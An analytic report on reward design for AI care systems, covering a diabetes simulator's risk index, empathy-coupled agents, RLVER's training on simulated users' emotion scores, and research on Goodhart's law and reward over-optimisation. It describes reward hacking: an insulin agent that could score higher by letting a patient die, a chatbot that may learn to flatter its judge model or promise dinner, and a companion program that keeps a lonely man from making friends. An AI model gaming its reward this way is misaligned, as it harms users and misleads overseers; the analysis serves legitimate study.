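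To turn a reading into a reward, several of these papers use a risk index named after the control engineer Lalo Magni. For a glucose level $g$ in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the risk is

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\left[3.5506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

and the reward is the risk with a minus sign in front. The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) gives the best level as 144, where the formula's risk is still below 0.1. Take one reading 90 points below 140 and another 90 points above it.

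| Reading | $(\ln g)^{0.8353}$ | Minus 3.7932 | Times 3.5506 | Squared, times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg/dL (low) | 3.125 | −0.668 | −2.373 | 56.3 |
| 230 mg/dL (high) | 4.115 | 0.321 | 1.141 | 13.0 |

The AI's penalty for the low reading is more than four times its penalty for the high one. Glucose would have to reach 400 to incur the same penalty as a reading of 50. Penalizing lows more heavily makes medical sense, because low glucose can kill someone within hours while high glucose usually does its damage slowly, but someone chose the exact ratio.

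Every reward under this formula is zero or negative, so if the run ends when the patient is about to die, the AI stops losing points. *The impact of temporal resampling* therefore subtracts 10,000 points when glucose goes below 10 or above 600 and the run ends early. That penalty may still be too small. With a reading every three minutes and later rewards counted in full, the AI would lose about 12,500 points if the patient stayed at 230 for the full 48 hours. An AI that could do no better than this would score higher by letting the patient die in the first hour.

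The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers that dose a patient automatically. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes this as a substitute for animal testing. Several papers call the simulator "FDA-approved", which sounds broader than what the FDA accepted. A developer may test a controller on virtual patients before trying it on real ones, but the virtual tests do not replace trials on people. The FDA's acceptance also does not make the risk index a measure of how well a patient's life is going.

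The index's equations leave out a lot of what matters to a patient. They don't include a diabetic fifteen-year-old's wish to eat cake at a party without doing sums first, or a fear of night-time lows so strong that she deliberately keeps her glucose too high. Some newer work models a little of the patient's behaviour. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the AI only recommends insulin and meals, and the outcome depends partly on whether the simulated patient complies. That is more realistic, but there is probably much weaker evidence for any equation about when people ignore advice than for how insulin moves glucose, which physiologists have measured for decades.

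### Agents with needs

In the diabetes simulator the AI has no needs of its own. Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University and Kingson Man of the company Feeling Machines studied agents that do, and asked when one would look after another. In Yoshida and Man (2024), *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, each agent has an energy level that falls over time and rises when it eats. The reward comes from homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal state within a range it can survive. A quantity called the drive, $D$, measures how far the agent's energy is from its ideal level, and the agent earns a reward when the drive falls:

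$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that scales the reward. In one of the environments, the ideal level is 0, $D$ is the square of the energy level, $\beta$ is 100, each time step uses 0.003 of energy, and a meal adds 0.1. An agent that eats at −0.30 moves to −0.203, and its reward is $100 \times (0.0900 - 0.0412)$, or about 4.9. At −0.05, the reward for the same meal is only 0.03. At +0.05, the agent is already above the ideal level, so the reward for eating is −1.9. A reward that simply counted meals would teach the agent to eat without limit.

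Yoshida and Man compared two things that people might mean by empathy. An agent with cognitive empathy can observe its partner's energy level, which enters its network as one more input, like a gauge on a dashboard. An agent with affective empathy is coupled to its partner, so that the partner's drive becomes part of its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The experiments used $w = 0.5$, so a partner's hunger counted half as much as the agent's own. They included agents with neither kind of empathy, with each kind alone, and with both.

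The simplest environment imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at each step high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes for either of them. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. An uncoupled Possessor gets nothing in return. A coupled one gains 1.47, half of the fall in the Partner's drive, so passing gives it a net gain of about 1.18. In this situation, any coupling weight above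 0.1 would make passing immediately worthwhile. When both are low, a coupled Possessor gains 2.94 by eating and 1.47 by passing, so it still feeds itself first.

The other two environments add movement. In the grid, the Partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five positions and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. In the two-dimensional field, both agents can move, eat and share. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until the other one feeds it, and occasional accidents drop an agent's energy to that level.

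In all three environments, agents helped their partners only when coupled to them. Yoshida and Man ran 20 training runs for each condition and measured how long both agents stayed alive. Agents with no empathy kept their food, as did agents that could see their partner starving but were not coupled to it. In the food-sharing environment, coupled agents that could not see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. Coupled agents that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

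This result is not very surprising in the food-sharing and grid environments, because the uncoupled reward contains no term that sharing could improve. Yoshida and Man's analysis of the food-sharing environment shows that eating is always best for an agent that looks after only itself, so an algorithm that maximises that agent's reward will not share. The experiments also show that ordinary training finds the sharing behaviour once the reward includes a term that sharing can improve, even when sharing takes a sequence of five or six moves.

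The field is a better test because an agent there may need its partner to rescue it later, which gives it a selfish reason to keep the partner alive. Even so, agents did not help without coupling. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. The agents could hardly have learned to help in order to be rescued later. Agents trained with less discounting might help without any coupling.

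These first experiments gave the agents direct access to each other's energy levels, which nobody has with a real person. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, removed that assumption for the food-sharing and grid environments. Each agent now has an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its internal state. The Possessor knows its own state and its own expression, so it can learn to work backwards from one to the other. It trains a decoder $\text{dec}$ on its own data to minimise the average of

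$$\left\lVert \text{dec}(v_{\text{self}}) - s_{\text{self}} \right\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is an expression and $s$ is the state behind it. Then it applies the same decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the result as an estimate of the Partner's energy. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the grid. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of feeding the Partner's expression into the network.

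| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observing only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Learning to read expressions clearly helped the agents that had both kinds of empathy. For agents with coupling alone, the difference was within the margin of error. Even a decoder with random weights kept the Partner alive much longer than no coupling did. This result surprised Yoshida and Man, and they do not fully explain it.

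The method depends on both agents having identical expression networks. This resembles Hewson's assumption that other people want what the model wants, except that here the programmers made the assumption true. A chatbot has no hunger or fatigue of its own to train such a decoder on. People also differ in how they show what they feel, and some hide it, whereas the agents in these experiments cannot hide their hunger.

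### Language models that play people

In July 2025, a team at Tencent released *RLVER*, which is built on the team's own testing tool, SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge). The state in SAGE combines a fixed character profile with the conversation so far and an emotion score from 0 to 100, both of which change.

The profile begins with three personality keywords, three sentences that the character might say to a friend, and an age, all chosen at random. A language model expands these into a persona with a name, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking, then writes a background story around a topic and a hidden intention. It is also told to describe which kinds of reply will raise the character's emotion and which will lower it, so it writes part of the scoring criteria before the conversation starts.

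After each reply from the AI, the language model playing the character updates the emotion score in one call and writes the character's next line in another, using the new score as an instruction about his mood. Between 40 and 70 he has no strong feelings, and between 10 and 40 he is rather negative. At 100 he thanks the AI and says goodbye. A high score makes the character act cheerful, so the score causes his behaviour as well as measuring it.

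Wang and colleagues call the resulting reward, $e_T/100$, "verifiable". The term comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In *RLVER*, a program can check that the changes in emotion add up to the final score, but not whether a reply that the model marked +6 should have been marked +2.

### What training on the score did

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with two algorithms: PPO, which learned from one conversation per scenario, and GRPO, which compared four. They also trained versions that wrote private reasoning before each reply. They tested the trained models on 100 new scenarios of the same kind and on everyday chat, which was not part of the training.

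| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 brought a small model level with much bigger commercial models of the time. In everyday chat the same model rose only from 37.8 to 62.1, about 20 points short of those commercial models, and 30% of its conversations still ended with a score below 10. Some of what it learned was evidently useful outside the training scenarios, but much of it was specific to them. The smaller differences between the trained versions may not mean much, because the GRPO model with reasoning scores 72.0 in the table but reached 83.8 at one point on a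 sample of 30 test conversations.

Wang and colleagues also built a harsher simulator, whose characters reveal less about what they feel and respond well only when the AI addresses what they actually want. These characters reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary simulator. Training with the harsher simulator produced a worse AI than training with the ordinary one.

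| Training | Tested on ordinary simulator | Tested on harsher simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator, with reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harsher simulator, with reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary simulator, no reasoning | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harsher simulator, no reasoning | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with the harsher simulator did worse even when tested on it, so the gap isn't only because models do better on the simulator they trained with. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model early in training rarely says anything a reserved character likes, and so gets too little feedback to improve. That seems right, and it means a developer may have to choose between a simulator that is easy to learn from and one whose characters are hard to please for good reasons. Wang and colleagues say the ordinary simulator may respond positively to general encouragement that has little to do with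 the character's goal.

In the best of the trained models, the frequency of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on their measure, and praise also became much more common. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every run. But the model got better at timing it, so that by the end a piece of advice raised the score on average instead of lowering it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow problem-solving to authentic empathy, and say the reward kept the AI from using advice as a low-effort shortcut.

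The low figures for analysis and advice are odd, given what the characters wanted. In exactly half of the 500 training scenarios, the character wants advice that will really help (58 scenarios), a critical analysis of what went wrong (66), an understanding of why other people acted as they did (60), or help reflecting on their own part in it (66). If the score had depended mainly on meeting these intentions, we would expect more analysis and advice. The low figures don't prove that these characters didn't get what they wanted, because a language model did the counting and may have put questions that prompt reflection in another category. But we would expect figures like these if nearly every character gave a warm reply a good score.

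The office worker from the earlier example wanted praise. The trained model tells him that speaking up took courage and adds, "That is leadership, whether people recognize it right away or not." It never asks what his idea was. The version without reasoning offers to go over a written version of the idea that evening and says, "We can grab a bite later too." Wang and colleagues had instructed both versions to talk as the user's friend. Under the scoring instructions, the score depends on whether a reply suits the character and his hidden intention, so a program's promise of dinner doesn't lower the score if the character believes it.

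### Whether the score resists reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Wang and colleagues claim that their method resists it, partly because the simulator outputs reasons for each change in the score and partly because the simulated users vary so much that no single trick should work on all of them.

Reply length is the only check they present as a test for reward hacking. Language models graded by other language models often learn to write more, so this is a sensible check, and the better scores did not come simply from longer replies. Their other tests bear on the question less directly. A language model graded the conversations for five abilities, including empathic depth and crafting solutions, and every trained version beat the original on all five. Scores on standard benchmarks changed slightly in mathematics (77.8 to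 76.6 for the best model), programming (26.7 to 28.0) and following instructions (70.4 to 68.6). These benchmarks show that the training did little general damage, but they do not test whether the model flatters people.

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, played the user in training and, by default, in testing. If DeepSeek-V3 gives higher scores when it receives a certain kind of compliment, the AI in training would learn to give that compliment, and the test would count this as an improvement in empathy. The new scenarios in the test don't fix this, because DeepSeek-V3 still does the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 also classified the strategies.

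Wang and colleagues report no experiment in which real people talked to the trained models. They also did not ask people to read the conversations and say which replies they would rather have had, though this would have been cheap. The model may therefore have become much more helpful, or it may have learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly when simulating upset people. Probably both happened to some degree. Few people would prefer the original model, so a large part of the early improvement is likely to be real. It is much harder to know whether the last 20 points are. The reward in the diabetes simulator can also be hacked, even though nobody disputes its arithmetic.

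### SAGE's own evidence of validity

Wang and colleagues rely for validity on earlier tests of SAGE by Zhang and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. This established psychological questionnaire measures the quality of a relationship, usually between a client and a counsellor, with statements about whether the helper understands, respects and is honest with the client. Clients did not fill in the questionnaire in these tests, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be if they had.

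DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user and wrote that user's inner thoughts. Zhang and colleagues then asked DeepSeek-V3 to rate those thoughts against 12 statements from the inventory, so the correlation shows that the model's numbers agree with the thoughts it wrote. The second correlation, 0.79, has the same problem. It is between the emotion score and ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally close the conversation was. DeepSeek-V3 gave these ratings too, using criteria drawn up by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

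Replacing the simulator's language model is more informative. Zhang and colleagues had four models play the user and rank the same ten chatbots. The rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). The score is therefore not just a quirk of DeepSeek-V3, though the four models learned from similar text and could make the same mistakes. But none of the ten chatbots had been trained against the simulator. A chatbot trained for hundreds of updates to score well with DeepSeek-V3 might or might not keep its high rank with the other three models. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by repeating their test with a different model as the user.

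In the one check with people, four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts and judged whether the character's emotion should go up or down. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time, and their majority view matched it 90.0% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, so the simulator did about as well as a person could. They also found 89.5% of the simulator's inferences reasonable.

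This is the best evidence in the paper, and it suggests that the simulator usually moves the score in a sensible direction, but it is a limited test of a reward. Guessing would agree about half the time. The annotators judged only the direction of each change, whereas the reward depends on the size. They also had the same information as the simulator, which would include the notes about which replies please the character, so some of the agreement may come from those shared notes. They were also predicting how a fictional stranger ought to feel, and disagreements between patients and carers suggest that people are not always good at judging even how their own relatives feel.

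Zhang and colleagues also point out that their ranking differs from that of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by real users' votes. GPT-4.1 came second on SAGE and ninth on Arena. They conclude that SAGE measures social understanding that Arena does not. They may be right, since people use chatbots for many things besides comfort, but the rankings would also differ if the SAGE score were wrong.

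### Other training on simulated emotion

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* presents LUSTER, a system designed to help people with practical tasks without annoying them. It uses a database of possible options. Its simulated user produces a next line and one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or abusive. A fixed table converts the emotion to +1, 0 or −1.

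LUSTER learns from comparisons within a single situation. The system writes several replies to the same message, the simulated user reacts to each of them, and the reward for a reply with emotion value $m$ is

$$\frac{m - \text{mean}(m)}{\text{SD}(m)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the replies to that message. Suppose three of four replies get +1 and the fourth gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the three good replies earn about 0.58 each and the other loses 1.73. If all four get the same reaction, the program discards them, because they contain no information about which reply was better. This removes some of the unfairness of rewarding a system for the mood that a user arrived in. *RLVER*'s GRPO version likewise compares conversations that start from the same place, although it scores them only at the end.

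LUSTER also receives a separate reward for completing the task over the whole conversation, so it would miss that reward if it pleased the user without doing what he asked. The researchers also had people evaluate the system, which Wang and colleagues did not. They report that the emotional reward improved both task success and users' sentiment ratings overall, with mixed effects on how accurately the system expressed information. Most of the difference was in how it repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and closed the conversation. These skills matter less than responding well to grief or loneliness, but they are easier to check.

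Another approach does not use a simulated subject's score. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot with separate reward models for empathy and for sounding human. In the empathy training, a reply earned +1 only if it beat a reference answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and rated at 3 out of 5. For the other reward, a model guessed whether a human or a machine had written the text. When that model learned from replies without their context, the chatbot could score well with lines that sounded human but made no sense in the conversation. Here a judge infers what the user would want and grades the reply without playing the user's next turn, so the score is still a model's opinion but is not presented as the user's own.

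### Where each score gets its authority

The three main simulators differ most in why anyone should believe the final number.

| | Diabetes simulator | Yoshida and Man's agents | SAGE and *RLVER* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Glucose and insulin in the body | Energy level of each agent | Profile, conversation and emotion score |
| AI's action | An insulin dose | Eat, pass or fetch food | A reply |
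| What changes the state | Equations from physiology | Rules the programmers wrote | A language model's judgement |
| Reward | Minus the glucose risk | Fall in the agent's drive, including the partner's if coupled | Final emotion score divided by 100 |
| Basis of the score | Measurements of real bodies | Definition | A language model's opinion |

A virtual patient's glucose level is calculated from equations that researchers fitted to measurements. If the equations are wrong for some kind of patient, a blood sample from such a patient will show the error. Doctors can disagree about whether 50 mg/dL should count as heavily as 400 in the score, but anyone can read the formula that sets those weights. The drawback is that the score covers only one aspect of health.

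The energy score of Yoshida and Man's agents cannot be wrong, because there is nothing more to how such an agent is doing than its score. This makes the experiments useful for studying motives, since a bad measure of the partner's wellbeing can't be the reason an agent doesn't help. But the score by itself has no bearing on any real subject. A designer who replaced the partner's energy with a person's wellbeing would face all the measurement problems that the experiments avoid by defining wellbeing as energy.

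SAGE covers far more of what matters in a person's life than the other two, since its characters can be humiliated at work or worried about a parent. It is also the only one of the three in which neither a measurement nor a definition fixes the score. The training is meant to help real office workers, and for them the emotion score is a prediction, even if one treats it as correct by definition for the fictional office worker, in the way that a novelist decides how a character feels. Testing that prediction would mean asking people in the character's position how they felt after the same replies.

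## How optimising a wellbeing score can lower wellbeing

Even if researchers ran that test and found that the emotion score matched how real people felt, training could still break the match. Training would push the model towards whatever replies score highest, and the test would not have covered those.

### A carer with ten hours

In an invented example, a carer visits a man recovering from a stroke. She spends $s$ hours a week soothing him, by keeping him company and taking his mind off his troubles, and $h$ hours restoring his ability to walk and dress. His answers to a weekly mood questionnaire depend mostly on the soothing, while his wellbeing depends mostly on getting his abilities back:

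$$\text{score} = 3\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{h}, \qquad \text{wellbeing} = \sqrt{s} + 3\sqrt{h}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either activity helps less than the one before. When the carer splits two hours evenly, the score and his wellbeing are both 4. When she splits ten hours evenly, both rise to 8.94. She then divides the same ten hours in whatever way gives the highest score.

| Hours soothing | Hours restoring ability | Score | Wellbeing |
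|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| 6 | 4 | 9.35 | 8.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 9.67 | 7.84 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.90 | 7.07 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 |

The score peaks at 10 with nine hours of soothing and one of restoring, by which point wellbeing has fallen to 6. The man is still better off than with two hours of care, but much worse off than with the even split. A carer who maximised his wellbeing would instead spend nine hours restoring his abilities and one soothing him, which would bring his wellbeing to 10 and his score down to 6.

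The more hours the carer moves, the more wellbeing the man loses for each point gained in the score. The first hour raises the score by 0.40 and lowers his wellbeing by 0.50, while the last raises the score by 0.10 and lowers his wellbeing by 1.07. If she stopped an hour short of the maximum, the score would be only slightly lower and his wellbeing would be much higher.

### Why early agreement proves little

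Suppose a researcher validates the questionnaire before anyone optimises it, using carers who all split their time evenly between the two activities. Some carers give more hours than others, and more hours raise both the score and wellbeing, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. But the data don't show how changing the split affects either one, and the split is all that optimisation can change when the total is fixed at ten hours.

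More varied data would not help much. Suppose there are ten carers: two work 2 hours, two work 4, and so on up to 10. In each pair, one carer spends 60% of the time soothing and the other spends 40%. The correlation between score and wellbeing is 0.92, which is high by the standards of questionnaire design. Yet within every pair, the carer with the higher score has the patient with the lower wellbeing.

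The evidence for SAGE's emotion score has the same limitation, since none of the chatbots in those tests had trained to raise it.

### Goodhart's law and what a score leaves out

The general idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the wording of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". That paper models a flawed reward as a mixture of a reply's true quality $q$ and a feature $f$ that people happened to reward but that does not make a reply good:

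$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha) f$$

Warmth and thoughtfulness may go together in ordinary replies, because a thoughtful answer is often also warm. Training raises their combined score, and if warmth is easier to produce, most of the increase will come from warmth. The paper includes a small example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive.

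*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the damage from optimising an incomplete goal has no limit. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal, and score higher.

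If the questionnaire in the stroke example ignored ability altogether, the carer would spend all ten hours soothing. The man's wellbeing would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, lower than when she came for only two hours.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. An even allocation puts each at 5, for a total of 20. If the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement, it raises those two to 7.07 each and cuts diversity and wellbeing to 0. The sum of the two measured attributes rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total for all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

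The loss can be unlimited only if two further conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the earlier example, the harm is limited because the carer's hours spent restoring ability cannot fall below zero, but a patient's health can fall much further.

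The theorem also depends on the attributes competing for the same resources. If walking practice were the most soothing thing the carer could do, a score that counted only soothing would produce plenty of walking practice. Part of a designer's job is therefore to find out which good things compete. Reassurance and questions may compete in conversation, for example, because a reply that reassures the office worker about his idea takes the place of one that asks what the idea was.

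### Selecting on a noisy score

A score can also go wrong with no trade-off at all, just because it contains random error. Suppose each possible reply has some effect on wellbeing, $W$, and the simulator's score is $W + E$, where the error $E$ is unrelated to $W$. Choosing the reply with the highest score selects for high wellbeing, but also for large errors in the reply's favour. If both have bell-shaped (normal) distributions with mean zero, the expected wellbeing of a reply with score $x$ is

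$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid W+E = x] = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_E^2}\,x$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances. When they are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. With both standard deviations equal to 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 replies would have a score of about 4.6 and a true benefit of about 2.3. A perfect score would have found a reply worth about 3.2.

Half of a large gain is still worth having, and in this case harder selection always brings more. That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose wellbeing is still normal, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. Replies that really are 20 standard deviations better than average essentially do not exist, while errors larger than 20 occur once in 400 replies, so a score of 20 is almost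 certainly due to error. At scores this high, the expected benefit falls as the score rises, from about 0.15 for a reply that scores 20 to about 0.03 for a reply that scores 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for RLHF. Developers usually penalise the AI for KL divergence, a measure of how far its choices have moved from the original model's. If errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing this penalty lets the best policy become arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with the penalty in place. The existing reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future rewards may differ because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

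*RLVER*'s score runs from 0 to 100, which limits the size of its errors but gives only limited protection. If a trick reliably raises a simulated person's score to 100 but would leave a real person no better off, an AI that uses it can't raise its score further by helping.

Random error in the score does not alone make people worse off on average than before training, because it only makes selection less effective. Wellbeing falls only if whatever raises the score does harm, either directly or by displacing something better.

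### The over-optimisation curve

Real training probably involves both random error and trade-offs, so researchers have measured what happens in practice. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They therefore let one "gold" reward model play the part of the people. Its choices served as training data for other reward models, the proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

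$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is gone by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain is 1.00 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.36 at 2.7, falls back to 0.98 at 5 and reaches zero at 7.4. Beyond that point the system is worse than before anyone trained it.

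The proxy score keeps rising after actual wellbeing peaks, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop. *RLVER* has this problem because the model that supplied the training reward also supplied the test scores by default.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled replies, without any training, also leads to over-optimisation. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent it either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the same formula fits. Correcting for the length of replies did not reduce the over-optimisation and might have made it worse. The reassuring result on length in *RLVER* therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of over-optimisation.

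### What work from 2025 and 2026 added

Gao and colleagues could describe how the curve depends on the size of the proxy model, but found no clean rule for how it depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose a proxy rests on $M$ comparisons, in each of which somebody said which of two replies was better, and let $K$ be the KL divergence that the developer allows. They prove that the average true gain $\Delta$, whatever the training method, cannot exceed

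$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality across replies and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that make sense for a given prompt. The bound is limited by the smaller of two quantities, the permitted movement and the information in the data. Letting the model move further than the data support therefore has no guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation.

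Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain rises slowly as data is added. If $p$ is 1%, 3,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, while a hundred times as many support at most 4.2, an increase of less than half.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, with or without noise in the comparisons. This confirms the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve and adds a warning about where the useful part of the curve ends. But the gold model was again a language model, so the fit measures how well one model can learn another's preferences. People are less consistent than a gold model, and they can be flattered.

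The rule does not directly give a limit for *RLVER*. DeepSeek-V3, which plays the simulated people in it, learned what upsets and comforts people from an enormous amount of text, and nobody can say how many comparisons that text is equivalent to. The principle should still apply, because training on a score cannot make an AI's replies better for people than the information in the score allows.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a different mechanism, in which the reward is right almost everywhere. An agent passes through an instrumental state, which is worth nothing in itself, to reach a terminal goal worth $M$. It then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designer mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of $M/20$. If a round trip to the terminal goal takes more than twenty steps, the agent earns more on average by staying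 in the instrumental state forever. The paper proves that even slightly confusing instrumental goals with terminal ones can cause severe misalignment.

Many goals in care matter mainly because they lead to something else. Imagine a companion program for a lonely man that earns 1 point for each pleasant conversation and 20 points if he makes a friend. The designer rewarded pleasant conversation because it builds the trust that might get him to a chess club, where he could make a friend. But once he has a friend, he does not talk to the program for the next thirty evenings. Thirty pleasant conversations would earn 30 points, so even this small reward means the program scores higher if it never mentions the club and he stays at home.

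### Insulin and lockdowns

Researchers can measure the damage from optimising a proxy exactly in simulations where they define both the proxy and the true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this for nine proxies in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, a video game and diabetes (with a version of the UVA/Padova simulator). Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused three of the four simulations and tested a remedy. In the diabetes simulation, one paper treats health as the proxy and money as the true reward, and the other does the reverse.

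| Simulation | Proxy, which training increases | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pan and colleagues | Low risk of dangerous glucose levels | Low expected cost of treatment |
| Diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues | A reward that puts the cost of insulin first | Low risk to the patient's health |
| Pandemic, both | Few infections and light restrictions | The same, with political cost included |

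In the diabetes simulation, Pan and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to keep the patient's risk low. The larger networks kept risk lower but used more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency room visit, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Pan and colleagues describe this from the point of view of a patient who is short of money. The experiment demonstrates that a cost left out of the objective can grow, but it does not show optimisation harming someone's health, because the simulated patient became safer.

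The pandemic simulation models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the AI sees test results and can tighten, relax or keep the restrictions, which have five levels. Larger networks learned to impose strict rules much earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, which is what the proxy rewarded. But strict rules with no visible emergency are politically unpopular, and the true reward dropped.

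The drop came suddenly, once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops like this for four of the nine proxies, so a developer who had tested a series of smaller networks could have seen steady results and expected them to continue. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. The detector that worked best on the pandemic task ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time. On one of the traffic tasks, the same detector did so only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

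In most of the cases examined, the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even in policies that had already gone wrong. The example of the ten carers, with its correlation of 0.92, therefore resembles what happens with actual policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to keep the trained policy close to a base policy, a way of acting that people already consider acceptable. For diabetes they used a policy that imitates a standard insulin controller, and for the pandemic they used one that imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and what governments did. This is called regularisation. RLHF already uses one form of it, a penalty on KL divergence, which compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situation.

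For insulin, comparing policies by their actions works badly. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time to save money looks almost identical to the base policy at every step, but the shortfalls add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy brings the patient into each state, which they call the occupancy measure. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (closer to zero is better).

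| Training | Diabetes (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no regularisation | −599.0 | −29.57 |
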